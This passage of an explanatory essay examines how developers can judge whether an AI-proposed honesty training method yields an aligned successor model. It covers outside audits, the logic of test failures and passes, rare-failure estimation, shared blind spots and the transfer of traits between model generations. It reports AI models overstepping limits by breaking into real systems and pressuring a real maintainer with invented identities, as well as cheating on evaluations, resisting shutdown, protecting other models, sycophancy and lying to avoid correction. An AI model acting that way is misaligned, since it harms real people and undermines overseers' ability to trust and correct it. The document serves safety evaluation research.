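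A successful attack is strong evidence because the developers can repeat it without having to trust the attackers' motives or an AI judge's opinion. If one or two people had found nothing in three weeks, that would have been much weaker evidence, since a misbehaving model could have far more time and make many more attempts.

Outsiders can also find faults by testing a model in a setting that its developer did not use. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes what happened. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. The model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people or organisations.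 Bot Mutiny reports that in one case it invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and several others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It notes that earlier system cards had already described both. AISI's test therefore added evidence of how far the model would go when it could reach real people. That access also made the test dangerous, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

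The other incidents show that preparing for an outside review can be useful in itself. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had given them one. Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were collecting transcripts for METR in August when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

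Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them. Claude was judging the behaviour of Claude models, so people or another company's model could usefully review a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

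Government testers have also found that models cheat on tests of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The US standards agency NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating and had people check every successful case it reported. This protects against reporting false alarms but, as NIST acknowledges, doesn't reveal how many cases the search missed.

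### Comparing companies on the same scenarios

A developer that tests only its own models may not know whether a cheating rate of 8% is unusually high. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models from several companies on 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
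| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to attribute to small biases in a judge. Google's two models are nearly 55 points apart, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats. The most useful comparison for judging a training method would be between two versions of the same model, one trained with the method and one without. Gray Swan could run this comparison without knowing what the method was.

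The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of its runs may be honest or may recognise the scenarios as tests. The rate also depends heavily on the scenario. For example, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in one designed to tempt it. If the tracker becomes a popular ranking, companies may also start training their models for the kinds of scenario it uses.

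### Access, time and shared tools

Most of these evaluators could see only what a developer allowed. During METR's November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers for access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it access and free use of their models.

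People also move between developers and outside evaluators. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is a sensible precaution, but similar conflicts will probably recur because few people have the skills for such work.

Evaluators often have to rely on what a developer tells them. Anthropic supplied drafts of its report and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5. In that evaluation, METR used OpenAI's answers to a checklist to judge whether its own results might be misleading, so false answers could have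 led METR to misjudge those results.

Outside evaluators also have little time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside four companies over a single month. Evaluators with so little time are likely to use existing benchmarks, which the developer may already have used to choose its training method. They also use AI to get through the material. An AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and METR used most of the free tokens Anthropic gave it to analyse data. If the developer and the outside evaluators rely on the same few models to read transcripts, they may all overlook the same fault.

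In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A legal requirement makes it harder for a company to refuse an audit, but auditors will still need good tests.

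Developers can test how well an outside evaluator detects faults by planting some. For the honesty method, they could send the evaluators the successor and 20 other unlabelled models, ten of them trained to lie. The evaluators would choose the questions and the judge, and the developers would agree in advance to let them publish the verdict. The evaluators' approval of the successor is evidence that it is honest if they flag eight of the ten lying models and one of the ten honest ones, but not if they flag one from each group, however independent they are.

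## What a failed test shows and what a passed test shows

A common view is that only a failed test is conclusive, because testing a successor model can refute the proposed training method but never confirm it.

### One lie against any number of true answers

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a single counterexample can disprove a universal claim that no number of passed tests could prove. Suppose an AI proposes an honesty training method and claims that models trained with it never lie. One lie would disprove this claim, but no number of true answers would prove it, because the next answer could be a lie.

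According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to reject a theory, because the observation may be mistaken. He also gave theories some credit for passing tests, provided the prediction was risky. For example, Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very unlikely according to the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations agreed with it.

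A claim that a language model "never" does something is also too easy to refute, because the model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

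Developers therefore need to know how often a successor lies, and a single lie is weaker evidence about that. If a model lies in one answer in 10,000, about 5% of 500-question tests will contain a lie. Finding a lie would make developers doubt that the rate is so low, but wouldn't rule it out.

### When the test is at fault

Before Popper, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why a failed prediction doesn't show which of the ideas behind it is wrong. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, and Duhem thought physicists could have kept the projectile theory by changing those assumptions. He compared physicists to a doctor, who has to work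 out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece.

When developers give a successor an honesty test, they assume that the question has a correct answer, the successor knows it, the instructions are clear and the judge will understand the reply. If the successor fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

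Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down before they had finished a task. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the instructions did not make clear whether the task or the shutdown mattered more. *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports that when they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it.

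Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which the wording and placement of the instructions also affected the resistance. The DeepMind researchers don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they argue that this test can't reveal one because unclear instructions affect the result too much. The failure still matters because real users also give unclear instructions, but it is poor evidence that a training method produced a model with aims of its own.

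*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways a test can wrongly fail a model. In one deception benchmark, 18% of the scenarios lacked the ground truth needed to tell whether the model was deceiving anyone. Two detectors that read models' internal activity often mistook honest sarcasm for deception. When the researchers rescored the same answers with different judge settings, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A developer who rejects models with a misalignment rate above 5% could pass or fail the same successor by changing the settings.

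A failure can also be real but occur only under unusual conditions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found scheming and sabotage almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Businesses almost never stressed it in their own prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown, and said their prompts hadn't stressed the goal's importance either.

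Duhem's point gives developers an excuse to keep a method they like, because they can always blame the test. Popper's remedy was to decide in advance which observations would count against a theory. Developers can do the same by writing down what will count as a failure before they train the successor. If they later blame the test, they should correct the supposed fault and rerun the test, as the DeepMind researchers did. They are better placed to do this than Duhem's physicists were, because they can often change one instruction or replace one judge and leave everything else the same.

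### How far each result should move an opinion

The slogan treats every test alike, but the strength of a result depends on the test's error rates. A *likelihood ratio* states how much more probable a result is if the model is misaligned than if it is aligned:

$$\text{failure: }\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}\qquad\qquad\text{pass: }\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

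Developers update their estimate by multiplying the odds of misalignment by this ratio. Suppose they think the successor has a 30% chance of being misaligned, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. They use a test that checks only for blatant lies, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A failure multiplies the odds by 12, to 5.1, which is a probability of 84%. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.42, to 0.18, which is a probability of 15%.

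Now suppose they use a broad test that flags anything doubtful, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.

| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| A failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by | 12 | 3.3 |
| Probability of misalignment after a failure | 84% | 59% |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 0.42 | 0.014 |
| Probability of misalignment after a pass | 15% | 0.6% |

In general, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass if the test misses misaligned models more often than it wrongly flags aligned ones. This is true of the narrow test, which misses 40% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. The broad test misses only 1% but wrongly flags 30%, so a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure.

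Popper's asymmetry is the extreme case where the false-alarm rate is zero, so a failure is conclusive. Duhem's argument is a reason to think the rate is never quite zero. If a test had 100% sensitivity, a pass would be conclusive too.

### Why a failure is usually the better evidence

Most alignment tests are more like the narrow test, because people can inspect a failure. If the successor deletes a file and reports that it is still there, anyone can compare the report with the system log, without having to trust the judge that flagged the case or the people who designed the test. Popper wanted scientific tests to rest on particular statements that others can check. He compared accepting such a statement to a jury's verdict, which a later court can overturn.

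Inspection lowers the false-alarm rate. Suppose people read every transcript that the narrow test flags and dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms but also one in twenty of the real cases. Sensitivity falls slightly, from 60% to 57%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. A failure now multiplies the odds of misalignment by 114 and raises its probability from 30% to 98%. After a pass, the probability is 16%, about the same as without inspection.

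In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, reviewers check that the flagged behaviour occurred, that it was harmful, and that the user's instructions did not ask for it or strongly imply it. They also check that the agent was working towards the harmful result and had not just made a mistake, such as misreading the screen.

The last criterion is the hardest to apply because, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out, the transcript alone may not show whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. The clearest cases are actions such as changing the program that scores the work, especially when the agent later acknowledges that this broke the rules. A failed honesty test therefore needs more checking when the evidence is a false statement than when it is an action such as deleting a file.

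Auditors can also produce failures by trying hard enough. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. If auditors find one bad answer after 10,000 attempts, they should report the number of attempts and search just as hard in a model trained without the method. Otherwise they won't know whether the failure is related to the training.

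People can also inspect a passed test, but they learn less from it than from a failed one. They may notice lies that the judge missed by reading the answers it accepted, but they can't read the lies that the successor would have told in answer to questions nobody asked. How much a pass shows therefore depends on which questions were asked, and developers usually have much less evidence about whether those were the right questions than about a transcript they can read.

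### What no failures in 300 trials shows

Passing a test can still support a limited claim about how often the successor fails. Suppose it answers 300 questions without a lie. If it lies with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of seeing no lies in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *rule of three* comes from finding the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

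A model that lies in more than 1% of its answers has less than a 5% chance of giving 300 answers without a lie. To rule out a lying rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developers would need about 30,000 answers without a lie.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, stress that a test with no observed failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. One of their examples is the anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 trials of the trained o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 1,100 cases a day.

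The limit applies only to conditions like those of the trials. If the 300 questions were 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the successor treated all ten wordings of a question alike, the developers would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10%. If the judge recognises only 60% of lies, 300 answers with no detected lie give a limit of about 1.7%. If the successor recognised the questions as a test, the calculation gives no limit on how often it lies elsewhere.

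### Estimating a rate too low to observe

Researchers can estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to happen naturally. Angell and colleagues did this with *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then collected answers from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they gave each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers collected.

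For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers from the altered model, the harmful one appears about 250 times, for a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably not have included the harmful one.

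Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that rewording a request could change the rate enormously. One request about spreading xenophobia drew a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about once in a million attempts. The worst of 25 rewordings, with much the same meaning, drew one 19% of the time. Even an accurate estimate for the original wording would have given a developer a very misleading impression of the model if they had measured no other wording.

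Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, which is the comparison developers need to judge a training method. In one experiment, they trained a model to write a secure piece of code. The original model and the trained one would typically both show no failures in 2,000 trials each, so a perfect score after training was no evidence that the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand trials to find the difference by ordinary sampling.

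Their method reverses the change that training made and exaggerates that reversal until the failure becomes common, then extrapolates back to the failure rate in the trained model. With up to about 1,000 checked answers, it could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

These two methods can estimate a failure rate even when no failures were seen, but someone still has to specify what counts as a failure and which inputs to use. Both methods need more access to the model than an ordinary user has. A judge that misses a kind of harmful answer will also miss it in the altered model. If the successor lies only when it could avoid being corrected, and none of the inputs offers that chance, the researchers may correctly estimate that it almost never lies on the inputs they used.

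### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a stricter standard for passes, which she calls severe testing. Under this standard, we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false (Mayo 2024). Mayo builds on Popper's preference for risky predictions and uses a test's error probabilities to measure its severity. If the successor is misaligned, the narrow test has a 60% chance of revealing it and the broad test has a 99% chance. The broad test is therefore a much more severe test of the claim that the successor is aligned.

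*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes a well-tested claim from a highly probable one. Suppose developers are 99% sure that a method works because they trust the proposer, and they run a test that any model would pass. Afterwards they are still 99% sure, but they haven't tested the claim. A reviewer who hears only "99%" can't tell whether it came from trust or from a demanding test. This matters when an AI proposes the method, because the developers' trust may rest on the AI's assurance that it works, which is what they set out to check.

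The same standard makes a modest claim easier to confirm than a sweeping one. Three hundred truthful answers are a severe test of the claim that the successor lies on fewer than 1% of such questions, because a higher rate would probably have produced a lie, but they are a poor test of the claim that it never lies. So tests can confirm claims about a training method, as long as developers only make claims that the tests would probably have disproved if they were false.

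Claims that a model is misaligned need severe tests too. Google DeepMind severely tested the claim "This model wants to preserve itself" by removing the confusion about instructions that could have produced the same behaviour. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend negative controls, such as sarcastic but honest answers that a deception detector should not flag.

### Using tests to discard methods

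Developers can more safely use the training methods an AI proposes if they rely on tests mainly to reject methods. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of methods work, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 methods, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, while 10 good ones and 810 bad ones fail. Developers who discard every method that fails are right 99% of the time, but those who trust every method that passes are right only half the time. This difference comes mostly from how many of the methods are bad to begin with. The calculation assumes that nobody has trained the models to pass the test.

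Wrongly accepting a bad method can also do much more harm than wrongly discarding a good one. Developers who discard a good method lose some time and computing power, and the proposer can suggest another. If they accept a bad one, they may use a misaligned successor for important work, including training the next model. They can therefore reject a method on evidence too weak to show that it is bad. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but ask researchers not to describe it as if it settled the question.

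Barnett and Thiergart propose a similar asymmetry for regulating tests of dangerous abilities. A sufficiently bad result would be enough to halt development, but a developer with a good result would still have to publish the assumptions behind the test and justify them to outside experts before continuing.

### Why discarding is not enough

A list of training methods may contain no good ones, so rejecting the methods that fail a test doesn't show that the remaining ones are good. The last method left after a hundred rejections could be just as bad as the others.

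A commenter on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* pointed out that methods may also succeed or fail together. Many of the proposer's ideas will work if alignment is fairly easy, but perhaps none will if it is hard. Asking for more ideas helps much less when alignment is hard, because the proposer may keep offering variations on the same mistake.

Developers can get some warning of this from the share of methods that pass. If they apply the narrow test to 1,000 methods, about 950 should pass if all are good and about 400 if all are bad. If 430 pass, these error rates imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 methods are good, about 52 of which passed. But the developers measured the error rates on planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. If the test misses 43% of the bad methods instead of 40%, about 430 should pass even if every method is bad.

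## Combining the evidence and deciding, one model generation at a time

After running all these checks, developers must still combine the results into one judgement about whether the successor is aligned, and then decide what to do with that model. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement an *overall safety assessment*, and they argue that it could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI involved is sabotaging the work.

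### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much an experiment on a model with a planted fault reveals about the model that developers want to release, and combining the evidence from many experiments that share assumptions. By contrast, proving a theorem has a clear standard of success, and people can judge well whether a photograph contains a bus even without one.

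People doing research without AI make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. If developers train research agents on reviewers' approval, the training will remove only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the agents' mistakes will not resemble human mistakes, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents can also produce more work than people can read carefully, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

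Trusting every AI-written paper a little less doesn't correct for an error that all of them share. One commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of the paper expected people to underuse AI research more than overtrust it. People might let millions of AI-written papers change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would, because they would know that some of the research is bad but not which parts. This is a reasonable prediction about how people will treat each paper.

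### Ten tests with a shared weakness

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. The paper gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose an aligned model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, and a misaligned model has a 30% chance. Each pass is then three times as likely from an aligned model. If the tests' errors are independent, passing all ten multiplies the odds of alignment by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Developers who began with even odds would then put the chance of misalignment at about one in 59,000.

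Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a blindness that lets misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones. After *n* passes, the factor in favour of alignment is

$$F_n=\frac{0.9^n}{0.1\times 0.9^n+(1-0.1)\times 0.3^n}$$

| Tests passed | Factor if errors are independent | Factor with a 10% chance of shared blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
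| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10.0 |

The factor can never exceed 10, because a misaligned model has at least a tenth of an aligned model's chance of passing everything. From even odds, the chance of misalignment is still 9% after ten passes, and more tests of the same kind cannot reduce it. Giving each pass less weight doesn't solve the problem if the developers still assume the tests are independent. Even if they treated each pass as only 1.5 times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one, ten passes would give a factor of 58.

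Passing an eleventh test with the same error rates but a different source of evidence, such as system logs, would raise the factor from 10 to 30. Developers could also check for the blindness by running the tests on models with planted faults. If the results justified lowering the probability of blindness from 10% to 2%, the ten original passes would give a factor of 50. In this example, developers should start looking for a different kind of test after the first three or four tests.

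Too many passes can even weaken the evidence that a model is aligned. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, showed that unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion once we allow for a systemic failure. Suppose the 10% risk is of a bug that makes the tests pass every model, aligned or not. The factor then peaks at 6.4 after four passes and falls to 4.1 after ten and 2.1 after twenty. If the tests work, an aligned model has only a 12% chance of passing all twenty, so a perfect record makes the bug more likely.

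Nobody knows how likely the tests are to share a blind spot, and past results may be a poor guide. Another commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary compared the problem to pricing complex debt before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from years when house prices only rose. Similarly, tests that worked on every earlier model could all fail on the first one that learns to recognise them. Developers can at least list the assumptions behind each result and see how much evidence would remain if any one of them were false.

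### Errors over successive generations

The same problem recurs with each new model. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, one generation of AI helps people produce the evidence that the next is safe, and the next does the same for its own successor. If each assessment has a 5% chance of containing a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one in ten generations is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

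To keep the total below 5%, developers would need an error rate of about 0.5% per generation.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If every assessment relies on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the total risk stays at 5%. But if the assumption is false, later assessments will repeat the mistake instead of revealing it.

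Correcting earlier errors can make a large difference. If developers have a 50% chance in each generation of finding and fixing an earlier error, the chance that an error remains in the tenth generation is about 10%. A 50% chance is plausible for faults that appear in ordinary use, do limited harm and leave people able to recognise them, but much less plausible for a fault that also affects the tools used to find it.

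### Faults that pass to the next model

Even an obvious fault can reach the next generation of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company eventually traced much of the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit spread to answers given without that personality, and reusing the models' own answers as training examples could reinforce it.

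The habit was harmless and easy to see, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data too late to keep the habit out of that model. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress it.

Filtering may also miss a trait that leaves no visible sign in the data. In *subliminal learning*, reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with a trait produces unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on the data acquires the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait can keep passing from model to model over many generations. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. After removing every answer that contained anything but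 digits and punctuation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations.

The first models mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that had accompanied the training examples, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference. Adding this difference from a tenth-generation model to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the instruction. The trait was therefore still present, although the behavioural test had not detected it.

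The researchers knew what trait to look for and had the first teachers for comparison. Developers searching for an unknown fault would have neither advantage. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's internal settings. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually required the same standard instruction in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with matching instructions and 13% without the instruction, close to the original model's 9%.

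Developers therefore have little reason to expect every trait of a proposer to pass to its successor through harmless-looking text. But they shouldn't assume that filtering the text is enough, especially when both models were developed from the same original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher agent's bias could also survive filtering, even though the actions left in the filtered data were less consequential than an ordinary model's. Copying those actions alone should have made the student more cautious.

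Whether a fault fades or grows also depends on how the models are trained. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When the models learned by imitation, most traits faded or stayed constant. Traits could reliably grow when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, but not when they restarted from the original model each time. Restarting is therefore a useful precaution, although it also removes any good changes.

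A training method's effect also depends on the kind of fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani used 108 models with planted faults to test seven methods of training a model to agree with itself. Across all seven methods, cheating fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. One method cut cheating by an average of 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19.

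Africa and Mani's explanation is that cheating took many forms, whereas sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Training for consistency tends to remove behaviour that varies and preserve behaviour that is stable. They expect scheming to be stable too, but did not test it. Sycophancy increased greatly in models that had only learned to predict text but hardly at all in those already trained as assistants, so the order of training matters. If a proposer recommends consistency training, developers should first find out which of the model's faults are already consistent.

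### The case for small steps

Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of making this process work. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on how training carries over to new situations, which oversight methods work, and how to detect scheming. People could then use the results to evaluate research they cannot test directly. This is a form of epistemic iteration in which AI systems do most of the work.

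In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes a race in which the level of capability a developer knows how to make safe must stay ahead of the capability of its most powerful system, all the way to superintelligence. Carlsmith considers failure plausible, because evaluation may not improve enough, AI systems may scheme, or developers may not allow enough time.

Leike's argument also relies on small steps. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that people need to align one system well enough for it to make more progress than they can, rather than find a permanent solution to alignment. That system's most urgent task would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. He was more optimistic by January 2026, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*. He thought the path from existing models to an automated alignment researcher looked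 continuous, so developers could adapt their safeguards gradually.

He also had evidence that developers can correct mistakes along the way. Anthropic's audits showed large improvements between the Claude models of May and November 2025. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, the company found that one dataset was making the model recognise tests much more often, which made the tests less reliable. Anthropic removed the dataset before release, and the model then recognised fewer tests and behaved better.

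But Leike could still read and understand what these models wrote. He considers alignment unsolved for models whose actions people cannot understand, and says his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards. A reader replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this may not happen when closely related models do all the research. These models also make small judgement calls throughout their work, such as what to plot and which results to mention, and people cannot check every one.

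Small steps are most useful when people can check the new model with methods they have validated on the old one. Small steps limit how much changes at once, which makes a new fault easier to trace, but they do much less to reveal a stable fault already present in the first model, because each successor would resemble a predecessor that had passed its checks.

### A worked decision

Imagine that the proposer's honesty method has been through all the checks. The developers have used it on a copy of their current model and have these results:

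- **Explanation.** Its predictions held, and the improvement disappeared when random choices replaced the judge's.
- **Known answers.** On fresh questions, false statements fell from 20% to 8%.
- **Planted faults.** Models trained to lie when a user mentions a deadline did so 5% of the time after the method, down from 80%.
- **Side effects.** Recognition of tests and refusals rose no more than in a control copy.
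- **Outside evaluators.** They caught eight of ten lying models, wrongly flagged one of ten honest ones, and passed the successor.

How much confidence the developers need depends on what they could lose. If a good method would bring a gain *G* and a bad one a loss *L*, they should go ahead when the probability that the method is good exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

| Decision | Loss compared with gain | Confidence needed |
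|---|---|---|
| Small trial on weak models | One twentieth | 5% |
| Limited use, on work people can check | 4 times | 80% |
| Training the next main model, which will help judge its own successor | 100 times | 99% |

There is no agreed standard for these ratios, and other developers could reasonably choose different ones. But Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers must show that each new system is aligned, so they should not require less confidence just because earlier models caused no trouble.

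The small trial was justified once the proposer had given an explanation with testable predictions and the code matched it. Limited use depends on whether the successor is honest in ordinary work. Suppose the developers start with even odds that it is. The tests that may share a blind spot multiply those odds by 10, and comparing the successor's reports with system logs multiplies them by another 3. The developers are then 97% confident that the successor is honest in ordinary work, so they can use it for tasks such as writing programs that have thorough tests.

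The decision to train the next main model with this method also depends on whether the method prevents lies when the stakes are high and nobody can check. A successor that lies only then might pass every behavioural test. If the developers think there is a 50% chance that the tests would all miss such a successor, passing them can at most double the odds that the method prevents these lies, which would raise the developers' confidence from 50% to at most 67%. Suppose they also have a detector that uses the model's internal activity, catches 60% of well-hidden planted lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If its errors are independent of the behavioural tests' errors, passing it too would raise their confidence to at most 83%. That is still far below 99%, so they should not train the next main model this way yet.

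More honesty questions would not raise the developers' confidence to 99%. They could reach that level by showing that the chance of a shared blindness is only 2%, but that would take good evidence that their tests catch hidden faults nobody planted, and few such cases exist. Alternatively, they could reduce the possible loss by training a model only slightly more capable than the current one, restricting it to research that people can repeat, and keeping the old model in case they need to return to it. If these precautions reduced the loss to ten times the gain, the developers would need 91% confidence. One more independent check as good as the detector would raise their confidence to 92%.

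Some results should stop the method whatever its average score:

- The code differs materially from the explanation, or the proposer tried to obtain the hidden tests.
- The planted lies continue while auditors find fewer of them.
- People confirm that the successor lied to avoid correction, and an equally thorough search finds no such lies in the control copy.
- The improvement disappears when the developers suppress the successor's recognition of tests.
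- The training has changed every source of evidence, so nobody can tell whether the successor improved.

After any of these results, the developers should return to the model they had before the training and look for the cause. They should also keep the successor's outputs out of the next model's training data, and delay training that model until they have found the cause.
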